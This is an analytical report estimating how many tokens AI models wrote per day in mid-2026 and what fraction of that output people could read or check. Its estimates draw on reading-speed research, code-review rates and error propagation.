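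Most chat replies probably have a reader, since somebody asked for each one and is usually waiting for it. The average of 1,500 tokens per user per day takes less than five minutes to read. People skim long answers and abandon some of them, but not because the daily volume is too much to read.

Agents, by contrast, often call the model without a new message from the user, as they did for 87% of model calls in the Copilot data. In one 31-round run that Bai and colleagues traced in detail, the model began by planning, wrote test scripts along the way and ended with a summary of the fix. A busy user is most likely to read the summary. Many programmers also look at the finished code, but they have little reason to go through every command and failed attempt that came before it.

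Heavy users couldn't read all of this output. By June 2026, the top 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by using several agents at once, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI research shows agents handling 8 hour tasks as Codex adoption soars* reports that Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens OpenAI's employees generate each week.

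Thompson lists one OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. If the output share was the same as in *TraceLab*, this person's agents wrote about 68 million tokens a day, or 450 reader-days of text. Staff at an AI company are not typical, but a few users like this can add more text to the world total than thousands of people who only chat.

### A check from installed chips

The number of AI chips in the world limits how much text models can write. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, or between 43 trillion and 1,700 trillion a day.

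The estimate is for a hypothetical case in which all 3.4 million of these chips run one large open model, Kimi K2.6. A chip handles each request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, and its calculation speed limits how fast it can do this. It then writes the output one token at a time. For each token, it has to fetch the model and the stored record from memory, so memory speed usually matters more than calculation speed at this stage.

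Calculating and fetching can overlap, so Epoch AI takes the longer of the two as the time for a batch of requests. This gave 36 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Real hardware is less efficient, and the result fell to 20 billion after Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 test runs. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit is 6 billion a second, and with 128,000 it is 500 million.

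The true capacity could be larger than the estimate because the chips represent only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and many requests go to smaller models that need less of it. Epoch AI also treats each request as a single exchange, leaving out the cached rereading that reduces the computing agents need. But the true capacity could also be smaller, because some of the chips train models or stand idle, and the largest commercial models may need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6.

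The check doesn't rule out any plausible amount of output, since even 250 trillion tokens a day would be within capacity with inputs of 25,000 tokens. It can't confirm the output share because it measures capacity rather than actual use. Epoch AI also cites an outside estimate of about 5 billion tokens processed worldwide each second, or 430 trillion a day. At eight input tokens per output token, this would include 48 trillion output tokens.

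### Output tokens a day

Output plausibly makes up 4% to 25% of all tokens. The lower end is close to the share implied by Epoch AI's 25:1 ratio of input to output for coding agents. It would also be the overall share if coding agents used two thirds of all tokens with an output share of 0.5%, and everything else had an output share of 11%. The upper end, from Thompson's 3:1 ratio of input to output, now looks high given how much of the growth has come from agents.

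The central value of 10% is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. It is above the 6% in the OpenRouter study because consumer chatbots and search summaries, which that study doesn't cover, probably have shorter inputs than programming. Some companies may also leave cached tokens out of their totals, which would raise the share. But if all of them count cached tokens and agents already account for six sevenths of the volume, the share could be as low as 2%.

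| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed tokens a day | 300 trillion | 550 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Output share | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| **Output tokens a day** | **12 trillion** | **55 trillion** | **250 trillion** |

The low and high totals are right only if the central estimates of processed volume and output share are both wrong in the same direction, so values near the middle are more likely than either extreme. In the central case, 5 trillion of the 55 trillion output tokens, or about 9%, are addressed to a person. The rest are mostly reasoning, code and commands.

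## How much can people read and check in a day?

One person can read about 19,000 tokens of English prose an hour, but a proofreader covers only about 3,000, and a programmer looking for errors in code about 2,000. A group's daily reading capacity also depends on its size and on how many hours its members can spend reading. Research on reading speed is plentiful and fairly consistent, but the sizes of most groups of readers are much less certain.

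### Reading speed

The figure of 238 words a minute comes from Brysbaert's 2019 review, which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read English non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, according to SCOPE's *Does reading speed matter?*, a summary of reading research. That range equals 14,000 to 24,000 tokens an hour. Fiction has shorter words on average, and people read it a little faster, at about 260 words a minute.

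Researchers used to believe that the average reading speed was 300 words per minute, according to Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023) in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate when Adults Read Short Texts*. At that speed, a reader-day would be 192,000 tokens instead of 152,000.

Some tests give far higher numbers. *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate* (Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates from 100 to 1,500 words a minute and attributes the differences to recording methods and test conditions. In the paper's own experiments, words appeared one after another in the same place, so readers didn't have to move their eyes. When the test measured only word decoding, the rate approached 1,200 words a minute. It fell to 800 once there were more words than short-term memory could hold. Word recognition therefore doesn't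 limit ordinary reading to 238 words a minute.

Brysbaert and Vantieghem tested 94 Dutch speakers over Zoom in 2020. Each silently read six texts of about 150 words, at the difficulty of a newspaper article, while a researcher timed them with a stopwatch. The median speed was 235 words a minute, and the middle half read between 204 and 276. The slowest person read 129 words a minute and the fastest 878. Participants only had to say when they had finished, so the fastest may well have been skimming.

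In this group, silent reading speed correlated moderately with vocabulary but not with how fast people could count or recite the months. A reader with a large vocabulary probably spends less time on each word, and practice at moving the eyes faster would not achieve that.

Nearly all of these participants were students or graduates, as in many reading experiments, so the average for all literate adults is probably below 238. Age makes a smaller difference. According to SCOPE, speed starts to fall at around 40 and is about 10% lower by 70. SCOPE also cites a review in which people read somewhat faster on paper than on screens, where they would see most AI output. Other studies found no such gap for tablets.

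### Other languages

Speeds in other languages are hard to compare in words a minute, because a word carries more information in some languages than in others. In *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)*, Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 654 people, mostly students, reading short encyclopedia-style articles in 13 native languages. Average speeds generally ranged from 150 to 350 words a minute. But the same article about the Roman god Janus had 139 words in Basque, 182 in English and 214 in Hindi, so a Basque reader at 139 words a minute and a Hindi reader at 214 would both finish it in one minute.

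SCOPE reports that reading times for the same information differ less between languages than reading speeds in words per minute do. Arabic is an exception. Its script normally leaves out short vowels, and its readers grew up speaking dialects that differ from the written language. Using the English speed for everyone is a reasonable simplification, but that speed will be somewhat too high for some large groups of readers.

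Many people would also have to read AI output in a second language. Kuperman, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *New data on text reading in English as a second language*, gave 660 people twelve English texts. The one group of native speakers, from the UK, read faster than most of the others. Comprehension differed much less, with 11 of the 16 groups averaging between 70% and 75% correct answers. An earlier study, which Berzak, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) cite in *CELER*, found that sentences took 20% longer to read in a second language. That would lower the hourly rate from 19,000 tokens to about 16,000. Both studies tested people who already read English fairly well, so beginners would slow down more.

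### Speed-reading and skimming

Training is unlikely to double the estimates of reading capacity by doubling reading speed. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research and concluded that people are unlikely to go from about 250 words a minute to 500 or 750 and still understand a text as well as before. It found a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and no technique that avoids it.

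The claims they examined went far beyond doubling reading speed. In 2007, Anne Jones, a six-time speed-reading champion, got through a new Harry Potter book in about 47 minutes, or more than 4,200 words a minute, and then summarized it for the British press. Another enthusiast claimed 30,000 words a minute. College-educated adults considered good readers read 200 to 400. A summary is weak evidence of full comprehension, since a reader can produce one from a general idea of the plot.

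Speed-reading courses teach people to take in more words at a glance and to suppress the inner voice. Some apps show one word at a time so the eyes don't have to move. These methods remove things that help readers understand, as the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review explains. One of these is the chance to look back at earlier words. In an experiment described in *One page of text* (Strukelj and Niehorster, 2018), comprehension fell when a computer masked each word after the reader had passed it.

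Rayner and colleagues say skimming can be two to four times as fast as ordinary reading, with lower comprehension. Strukelj and Niehorster measured a smaller gain. They asked 60 Swedish speakers to read 146-word pages normally, thoroughly, by skimming, and while looking for spelling errors. Each page came with five questions.

| Instruction | Time compared with normal reading | Change in score, out of 5 |
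|---|---|---|
| Read thoroughly | 32% longer | +0.35 |
| Skim | 43% shorter | −0.69 |
| Look for spelling errors | 29% longer | −0.72 |

The skimmers read about 1.75 times as fast as normal, or roughly 33,000 tokens an hour, and scored more than half a point lower out of five. Skimming may be good enough for deciding which documents to read properly, but it is a poor way to find a single false statement in a long report, because a skimmer doesn't look at every sentence.

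People who looked for spelling errors (last row) took longer than normal readers but understood less, about as little as the skimmers. They seem to have focused on the letters at the expense of the meaning. A person who has to check both the wording and the content of a text may therefore need to read it twice.

### Checking prose

In the Swedish experiment, checking was only slightly slower than reading, but the real difference is probably larger. The pages contained no spelling errors, so participants had nothing to correct, and the researchers measured how long people looked rather than how many errors they found.

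Professional proofreading is five to eight times slower than average reading. The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026) gives a typical proofreading pace of 7 to 12 pages of non-fiction an hour, at 250 words a page, based on a survey of more than 1,100 members about their work in 2025. An average reader would read 57 such pages in an hour.

The pace depends on the material and on the kind of problem the reader is looking for:

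| Task | Pages an hour | Tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity reading | 20–30 | 6,700–10,000 |
| Proofreading fiction | 10–15 | 3,300–5,000 |
| Proofreading non-fiction | 7–12 | 2,300–4,000 |
| Proofreading technical texts | 5–10 | 1,700–3,300 |
| Copyediting non-fiction | 5–9 | 1,700–3,000 |
| Developmental editing of non-fiction | 4–8 | 1,300–2,700 |

Sensitivity readers look for passages that might offend or misrepresent a group. Their task is the closest in the chart to content moderation, and they work more than twice as fast as proofreaders of non-fiction, presumably because they can skim most of the text. Developmental editors, who judge whether the structure and argument of a whole work are coherent, are the slowest.

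Freelancers reported these figures themselves, and their hours include marking corrections and writing queries as well as reading. A reviewer who only had to accept or reject a text could go faster. The chart's pace for fact-checking, 25 pages an hour, is hard to believe because looking up claims should take longer than checking punctuation. Both ends of the range are identical, so the figure may come from very few answers.

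About 3,000 tokens an hour, or nine pages, is a fair central value for checking prose, though a checker working at that rate may miss errors. Brysbaert and Vantieghem note that proofreaders often miss a wrong word that sounds right, such as "meat" where the writer meant "meet". AI models make few spelling mistakes, so their errors are more likely to be fluent sentences that are wrong. These can take much longer to find than a misprint, so 3,000 tokens an hour is probably an optimistic rate for finding them.

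### Checking code

Programmers measure checking speed in lines per hour. A 35-character line is about ten tokens, since C++ and Python typically have 3.4 to 3.7 characters per token. Line lengths vary widely, so the conversion is approximate.

The slowest and most thorough method is a formal inspection, in which team members study the code before going through it together. *Inspection rate*, a 1997 University of Washington lecture slide, gives a speed for each stage. The team covers 500 statements an hour in an introductory overview. Each member then studies the code alone at 125 an hour, and the group reviews it at 90 to 125 an hour.

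For 500 statements, the overview takes one hour, individual study four, and the review four to five and a half, so each person spends 9 to 10.5 hours. The slide's total is 40 person-hours, which fits a team of four. That is 12.5 statements per person-hour, or about 125 tokens if a statement is one line. At this rate a million lines would take 80,000 person-hours, in line with the slide's estimate of about 40 person-years.

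Most code review is lighter than this, with one or two colleagues reading a change before it goes into the program. The best-known speed limits come from SmartBear, which sells code review software. It advises reviewers to stay below 300 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Stricter advice is to review 100 to 200 lines an hour, for one to two hours at a time.

SmartBear's own account of its study, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* (AgileConnection), also recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once. Above 200 lines, reviewers found far fewer defects per line. The article doesn't explain the statistics or experimental controls behind this conclusion, and refers readers to a book for the details. SmartBear also had a commercial interest in promoting code review.

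In a summary of the study, the programmer Conley discusses a possible explanation for the drop, which is that reviewers may find defects at a steady rate for about an hour and then tire. A reviewer who found ten defects in an hour and then stopped would find one for every 20 lines in a 200-line change, but only one for every 100 lines in a 1,000-line change, even if the code were just as bad. Giving this reviewer more code would not increase the number of defects found, so a larger share would get through.

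Conley doubts that the rate is so steady, because it should depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience. This is a reasonable objection to the exact model, but the practical limit holds even if the rate varies, as long as attention fades after an hour or so.

| Method | Lines an hour | Tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBear's upper limit | 300–500 | 3,000–5,000 |
| Stricter advice | 100–200 | 1,000–2,000 |
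| Individual study before an inspection | 125 | 1,250 |
| Full inspection, per person-hour | 12.5 | 125 |

A central value of 2,000 tokens (200 lines) an hour is at the top of the stricter range and below SmartBear's limit. Formal inspection would be 16 times slower, so the choice of method matters more than any difference between reviewers.

All of these speeds predate AI-written code, and it isn't clear whether it would raise or lower them. Automated tests now catch many errors before a person looks at the code, so reviewers should have fewer to find. But reviewers rely on authors to annotate their changes and explain their decisions, and much of a model's reasoning is hidden from the people who use it. If agents also write more code than a task needs, each useful change takes longer to check, even if reviewers read the same number of lines an hour.

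A reviewer who checks 2,000 tokens of code an hour would need 40 hours to get through the 80,000 output tokens a day estimated earlier for an average Meta employee, if all of them were checked as code. Normally, though, a reviewer would look at only the final change.

Proofreading and code review demand close attention, so eight hours of either in a day would be unrealistic. The evidence on fatigue covers single sessions of one or two hours, so four hours of checking a day, with breaks, is an assumption about what people could keep up. In four hours, a person could check 12,000 tokens of prose (36 pages) or 8,000 tokens of code (800 lines). A reader-day is 13 times that amount of prose and 19 times that amount of code.

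### How many readers, and for how long?

About 5.4 billion adults can read. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024 and that the adult literacy rate was 88%. If those 739 million are the remaining 12%, there are 6.16 billion adults, of whom 5.42 billion are literate. Because 88% is rounded, the number of literate adults could be anywhere from 5.2 to 5.7 billion. *International Literacy Day, 8 September 2026* (2026), from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, still uses the 739 million estimate.

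Basic literacy is a low standard, and many of these people could not read a technical report at 238 words a minute, or at all. If all 5.4 billion read at that speed for eight hours a day, they would cover about 820 trillion tokens daily. At 175 words a minute, the bottom of the normal range, they would cover about 600 trillion.

How long people spend reading AI output matters more than how fast they read, because they are unlikely to spend their whole working day on it. Each minute a day that the world's literate adults spend reading adds 1.7 trillion tokens to their daily capacity. Fifteen minutes each would give 26 trillion, and an hour would give 103 trillion. Even these totals assume that people give up that much other reading or find the time elsewhere.

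The numbers of people in narrower groups are round assumptions, chosen to show the order of magnitude:

- **Knowledge workers**, whose jobs consist mainly of handling information: 1 billion. The total depends on where one draws the line, for example whether teachers, nurses and shop managers count.
- **Software developers:** 30 million. Estimates range from about 20 to 50 million, partly because some include students and hobbyists.
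- **Content moderators and data annotators:** 1 million. Moderators review what people post online, and annotators label examples or rate answers for AI training. Much of this work is part-time or goes through subcontractors, so the real number could be several times higher or lower.
- **People who work on AI safety:** 2,000. A broad definition that included security and policy staff would give a larger number.

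The table shows how much each group could read or check in a day if its members did nothing else. The figures are based on eight hours of reading, except where the table gives a shorter time, and four hours of checking.

| Group | People | Reading, tokens a day | Checking, tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literate adults | 5.4 billion | 820 trillion | – |
| Literate adults, one hour each | 5.4 billion | 103 trillion | – |
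| Literate adults, 15 minutes each | 5.4 billion | 26 trillion | – |
| Knowledge workers | 1 billion | 152 trillion | 12 trillion (prose) |
| Software developers | 30 million | 4.6 trillion | 240 billion (code) |
| Moderators and annotators | 1 million | 152 billion | 12 billion (prose) |
| AI safety staff | 2,000 | 300 million | 24 million (prose) or 16 million (code) |

Adding up the rows would count people more than once, because developers are also knowledge workers and everyone in the table is a literate adult. The table gives no checking figure for literate adults because most have no training in finding errors, and being able to read doesn't qualify someone to judge a legal argument or a program.

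The reading figure for developers applies to prose. Code takes longer to read, even when developers aren't looking for errors. At the lecture slide's overview pace of 500 statements an hour, 30 million developers could look through about 1.2 trillion tokens in eight hours. With 20 million developers the total would be 0.8 trillion, and with 50 million it would be 2 trillion.

Knowledge workers who read all day would have no time for their jobs. If they each read for one hour instead, their capacity would fall from 152 trillion tokens a day to 19 trillion. In practice, changing the assumptions matters least for the AI safety figure, because ten times as many people could still read only 3 billion tokens a day, about as much as a million average adults could read in ten minutes.

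## What fraction of AI output could be read, and how uncertain is the answer?

The world's literate adults could read all the text and code that models wrote in mid-2026 if each of them read for about 32 minutes a day and no two read the same page. The world's software developers could read about 8% of it, or check about 0.4% of it for errors, if they did nothing else all working day. Gaps in the data could make these figures three times too high or too low, but the answer depends far more on who counts as a reader.

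### From inputs to fractions

For developers reading full time, the central inputs to the formula are 30 million people, eight hours a day, 19,000 tokens an hour, 550 trillion processed tokens and an output share of 10%:

$$f = \frac{30 \text{ million} \times 8 \times 19{,}000}{550 \text{ trillion} \times 0.10} = \frac{4.56 \text{ trillion}}{55 \text{ trillion}} \approx 8.3\%$$

For a group that could read everything, it is more useful to ask how long that would take. Setting *f* to 100% and solving for the hours gives, for 5.4 billion literate adults:

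$$h = \frac{T \times q}{N \times s} = \frac{55 \text{ trillion}}{5.4 \text{ billion} \times 19{,}000} \approx 0.54 \text{ hours} \approx 32 \text{ minutes}$$

With the low estimate of output, it would take 7 minutes. With the high one, it would take almost two and a half hours.

The table applies the same division to the other groups. The columns are the low, central and high estimates of output tokens a day.

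| Readers | 12 trillion | 55 trillion | 250 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literate adults, eight hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Literate adults, one hour | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Literate adults, 15 minutes | 100% | 47% | 10% |
| Knowledge workers, eight hours | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Knowledge workers, one hour | 100% | 35% | 8% |
| Knowledge workers checking prose, four hours | 100% | 22% | 5% |
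| Developers, eight hours | 38% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Developers checking code, four hours | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Moderators and annotators, eight hours | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Moderators and annotators checking prose, four hours | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| AI safety staff, eight hours | 0.003% | 0.0006% | 0.0001% |

Using the high estimate of output instead of the low one divides the fraction that could be read by about 21. The choice of readers matters more, taking the fraction in the central column from everything down to one token in 180,000. Humanity as a whole could therefore read everything AI writes, at least in principle, but no professional group that might do the reading as its job could.

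Each adult's daily share would be about 10,000 tokens, or 30 pages, and would take 32 minutes to read. If the shares were a random sample of all output, about three of those pages would be text a model had written to someone. The rest would mostly be other people's code, commands to programs, and reasoning that the companies don't release. Much of it would also be in a language the reader doesn't know.

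The reading rows use the speed for prose. If all the output were code and developers only looked through it at the pace of an inspection overview, they could cover about 2% of it in eight hours.

These fractions are for mid-2026 and have probably fallen since. If all AI output had grown since June by the 40% that Rijo reports for Google's APIs, reading it would require every literate adult to read for 45 minutes, and developers could read 6% of it.

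### Google's output in May 2026

The same sum works for a single company. Pichai didn't split Google's 105 trillion tokens a day into input and output. At the 8:1 ratio that Epoch AI assumes for general use, one token in nine is output:

$$\frac{105 \text{ trillion}}{9} \approx 11.7 \text{ trillion output tokens a day} \qquad \frac{11.7 \text{ trillion}}{152{,}000} \approx 77 \text{ million readers}$$

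It would take 77 million people reading full time, more than twice the number of software developers in the world, to read Google's output. With the 15:1 ratio of input to output tokens from OpenRouter's traffic, the number falls to 43 million, and with Thompson's 3:1 it rises to 173 million. Some of Google's tokens are images and video, so reading only the text would take fewer people.

The volume looks less extreme per user. Google's search summaries alone have 2.5 billion monthly users, and 11.7 trillion tokens a day divided among them is about 4,700 tokens each, or 15 minutes of reading. Their actual share is smaller, because the total also includes hidden reasoning and what Google's models write for other companies' software.

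Checking Google's output at 12,000 tokens of prose per person per day would take about 975 million people, nearly everyone in the world who works mainly with information.

### Meta's output per employee

Meta's figures come from a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which an employee built to rank colleagues by how many tokens they used. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that the company's more than 85,000 employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is 23.5 million processed tokens per employee per day. At 25 input tokens for each output token, one in 26 is output:

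$$\frac{23.5 \text{ million}}{26} \approx 905{,}000 \text{ output tokens} \qquad \frac{905{,}000}{19{,}000} \approx 48 \text{ hours}$$

Epoch AI's rounded figure of a million tokens would take 53 hours to read.

The output share in the *TraceLab* recordings is much lower, at 0.34%. At that share, the daily output per employee falls to 80,000 tokens, which takes a little over four hours to read. Meta's staff could then read all of it, but doing so would take about half of every working day.

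The measured share is probably the better guide, since software engineers generally use the most tokens and much of their use probably involves agents. But it applies only if the dashboard counted the text that agents reread from a cache. One of the titles the dashboard awarded was "Cache Wizard", which hints that it did. If it didn't, output would be closer to 7% of the total, or 1.6 million tokens per employee per day.

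People also use these tools very unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Meta's top user used 281 billion tokens in the 30 days, about 400 times the average. At the *TraceLab* share, that person's agents wrote 32 million tokens a day, or 210 reader-days. According to Munis, some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their totals.

Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI estimates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6. One person would need 33 working days to read the Claude output, or 164 to read the Kimi output.

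Epoch AI extends these rates to the whole profession. A survey by the programming site Stack Overflow found that about 47% of developers used AI every day in mid-2025. That is roughly 14 million people. If they all used as many tokens as Meta's employees do, or as Apple's limit allows, they would generate between 10 and 350 trillion output tokens a day. The same 14 million people could read about 2 trillion a day.

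### Why the errors combine to a factor of three

Every input to the formula multiplies or divides the others, so it is natural to describe errors as ratios. For example, the output share has a central value of 10% and a plausible range of 4% to 25%, which is 10% divided or multiplied by 2.5. Describing the range as 10% plus or minus 15 percentage points would allow a share below zero.

Logarithms turn ratios into distances. On a logarithmic scale, 4% and 25% lie equally far from 10%, at a distance of 0.916 (the natural logarithm of 2.5). The logarithm of a product is also the sum of the logarithms, so the usual rule for independent errors in a sum applies: square each one, add the squares, and take the square root. With *k* for the factor by which each input could be off, and *K* for the combined factor:

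$$\ln K = \sqrt{(\ln k_1)^2 + (\ln k_2)^2 + (\ln k_3)^2 + (\ln k_4)^2}$$

The volume of AI output is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, from 300 to 1,000 trillion tokens around a central figure of 550 trillion. The number of words per token could be off by 20%. Normal reading speeds, 175 to 300 words a minute, are within a factor of about 1.3 of the average.

| Input | Factor either way | Logarithm | Square | Part of the total |
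|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output share | 2.5 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 65% |
| Processed volume | 1.8 | 0.588 | 0.345 | 27% |
| Reading speed | 1.3 | 0.262 | 0.069 | 5% |
| Words per token | 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.033 | 3% |
| **Sum** | | | **1.287** | **100%** |

The square root of 1.287 is 1.134, and e^1.134 is 3.1, so the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3.1 in either direction. Developers reading full time could therefore cover between 3% and 26% of AI output, and literate adults would need between 10 and 100 minutes a day to read all of it. The error would be a factor of seven if all four inputs were wrong in the same direction, but that rarely happens when errors are independent.

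Knowing the output share exactly would reduce the uncertainty most, bringing the combined factor down to just under 2. The companies could supply it right away, because they already bill customers separately for input and output. Knowing the processed volume exactly would bring the factor down to 2.6. Better reading research would hardly help, since the factor would still be 3.0 even if the reading speed and the words per token were known exactly.

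Uncertainty about the number of readers adds a negligible error for literate adults. For developers, estimated at 20 to 50 million, it raises the combined error factor from 3.1 to about 3.4. The number of moderators and annotators could be several times higher or lower, so the error it adds may be as large as the error in the output share.

### Are the errors independent?

The errors in the estimates of total tokens processed and the share that is output are probably not quite independent, because agents reread text, which raises the total and lowers the output share. If uncounted agents bring the world total above 550 trillion tokens, the output share is likely to be below 10%, and the two errors partly cancel when the total is multiplied by the share to estimate output.

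Some evidence supports this link. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* summarizes a study by the research group Exponential View, in which total tokens grew about 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026 while output tokens grew about 30-fold. The output share therefore fell by nearly a quarter. The output figure seems to leave out reasoning tokens, so the share of everything models wrote may have fallen less. A moderate link between volume and share (a correlation of −0.5) would reduce the combined factor from 3.1 to 2.4.

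On the other hand, the factors in the table are judgements and not measured intervals, and people tend to make such ranges too narrow. Other published world totals are a way to test the one for volume:

| Source of the total | Period | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 165 trillion |
| Kindig | July 2026 | 370 trillion |
| Exponential View, as Epoch AI quotes it | One quarter | 440 trillion |
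| Exponential View, as The Business Engineer quotes it | Mid-2026 | 990 trillion |

The highest total is six times the lowest. If we treated that whole spread as uncertainty, the volume could be off by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction, and the combined error would be a factor of about 3.7.

The lowest figure, from Goldman Sachs, can't be right for mid-2026. Goldman expects a 24-fold rise to 120 quadrillion tokens a month by 2030, which implies a starting point of 5 quadrillion a month, or 165 trillion a day, but Google and ByteDance together reported 285 trillion a day. Kindig (2026), in *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts*, quotes a slightly higher Goldman estimate of 5.6 quadrillion a month and also considers it too low.

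Kindig's article gives no method for its own total of 370 trillion tokens a day. It also presents a Microsoft figure of 100 trillion tokens in a quarter as current, though Interconnects had already quoted it in 2025. But the article also reports that Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day in mid-July. The central estimate allows only 60 trillion a day for all companies outside China other than Google and OpenAI. That is probably too small, since it has to cover Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI as well as Fireworks.

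Exponential View's two figures may differ because they describe different dates. One is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month, and the other, as given by The Business Engineer, is over 30 quadrillion a month. The study puts growth at 14-fold a year, which is a factor of 2.4 in four months. If the lower figure covers January to March, growth at that rate would bring it to about 32 quadrillion a month by June.

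If that interpretation is right, the actual volume in mid-2026 was about 1,000 trillion tokens a day, near the top of the range. If output was still 10% of that volume, reading all of it would take every literate adult nearly an hour a day, and developers could read less than 5% of it. These results are well within the factor of three.

### Definitions move the answer further than data

Even if more data settled how many tokens models write, the fraction would still depend on what "could be read" means. The next table shows how much the fraction changes, before the cap at 100%, when one definition replaces another and everything else stays at its central value.

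| Choice | One answer | Another answer | Change in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads | All literate adults | Software developers | 180 times smaller |
| For how long | Eight hours a day | 15 minutes a day | 32 times smaller |
| How carefully | Reading for eight hours | Checking code for four hours | 19 times smaller |
| Which output | All text and code | Text addressed to a person | 11 times larger |

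The choice of readers alone affects the answer nearly 60 times as much as the combined error in the data, and the effects of the other choices multiply with it. The same data imply that literate adults have 160 times the capacity needed to read everything that models address to people, but that developers could check only 0.4% of everything that models write. These two answers differ by a factor of nearly 40,000.

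These choices don't belong on the logarithmic scale with the errors, because there is no true number of readers to estimate. A range for the output share expresses doubt about a number that somebody could look up. Averaging over the groups of readers would give a figure that does not describe any of them.

The fraction depends on what counts as output as well as on who counts as a reader. Models address about 5 trillion tokens a day to people. If the world's literate adults divided that text among themselves, each could read their share in three minutes. Developers reading full time could cover about 90% of it, and a million moderators could cover 3%. Most of the difficulty in reading AI output therefore comes from the text that models write for themselves and for other programs.

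Deciding which output counts as text for people is partly a matter of judgement. If an agent writes a program and its user runs it without opening the file, nobody reads the code, though the user may depend on it heavily. Counting all code as text for people would make the fraction much smaller, and counting only the summary at the end of the agent's work would make it much larger.

### Altman's world average

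A remark by Altman offers a rough check on the total. He spoke at "Intelligence at Work", an OpenAI event for business customers, on 2 June 2026, according to the Miami Herald. He said that six and a half years earlier, the heaviest user at OpenAI used 100,000 tokens a month. Today, he said, "that is about the per capita average in the world", as quoted by The American Bazaar.

A hundred thousand tokens of English take a little over five hours to read, or about ten minutes a day over a month. An average of 100,000 tokens per person per month comes to 830 trillion tokens a month for 8.3 billion people, or 27 trillion a day.

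Altman's figure conflicts badly with the companies' own disclosures. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month come to 386,000 for each person on Earth, nearly four times Altman's average for all companies together. The central estimate of 550 trillion tokens a day comes to about 2 million per person per month, 20 times his figure, and even the low estimate of 300 trillion a day comes to 1.1 million.

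Altman may have meant output tokens, in which case the world's models would write 27 trillion a day, half the central estimate but well within the range. But he compared the average with OpenAI's top user, who uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That number almost certainly includes input, because writing that much in a month would mean writing 38,000 tokens a second. GPT-5.5 writes about 30 to 35 tokens a second for one user, by Epoch AI's spot checks, so more than a thousand copies would have to run continuously. If the average counts only output, Altman was comparing two different units.

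He may also have divided OpenAI's own traffic by the world's population. OpenAI's APIs processed 22 trillion tokens a day in March and perhaps 30 trillion by June, or between 80,000 and 110,000 tokens per person per month. This explanation fits the number best, but it leaves out ChatGPT and isn't what he said.

The world average of 100,000 tokens per person may also have been out of date. By mid-2025, Google alone was processing about 980 trillion tokens a month, according to a figure cited by Litowitz and colleagues. That is 118,000 per person, so the average would have been out of date by about a year. OpenAI's API traffic also grew quickly. It averaged 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and had more than doubled by March.

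Finally, the increase from 100,000 to 100 billion is exactly a million-fold, so the speaker may have rounded generously to get that contrast.

If Altman's figure is a world average for processed tokens, it is too low by a factor of at least four, based on Google's total alone. If it is an average for output tokens, it is believable and would double the readable fractions, so developers could read 17% of the output. Nobody knows which he meant, so his remark is weak evidence that 55 trillion is too high. Exponential View's larger volume is somewhat better evidence that 55 trillion is too low.

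### Did AI output pass human output in June 2026?

AI probably does not produce more tokens than people speak and write. The central estimate of 55 trillion output tokens a day is a little under a third of the 176 trillion tokens of human speech and writing that Thompson expected AI to overtake.

Even with Thompson's higher output share, the projection falls short of the human total of 176 trillion tokens a day, since a quarter of 550 trillion processed tokens is 138 trillion. If output were 10% of processed tokens, AI systems would have had to process 1,760 trillion tokens a day to reach the human total, far more than any published figure.

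If the volume was 1,000 trillion tokens a day, as Exponential View's later figure suggests, an output share of 18% would have been enough to cross Thompson's threshold. But the volume and the share would both have to be well above their central values, and the growth of agents tends to push them in opposite directions. Combining the errors in those two inputs alone gives a range of about 18 to 163 trillion output tokens a day, just short of the threshold.

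AI output could more easily exceed the human total if that total were lower. Altman's 2024 figure of 100 trillion words a day, which Interconnects reprinted, equals 133 trillion tokens. That is within the range but more than twice the central estimate.

Including video could also change the answer. If half of ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens were generated video, adding those 90 trillion to the text and code from everyone else would bring output to about 136 trillion tokens a day, close to the human total. But Thompson's comparison is with words, and video tokens can't be converted into words.

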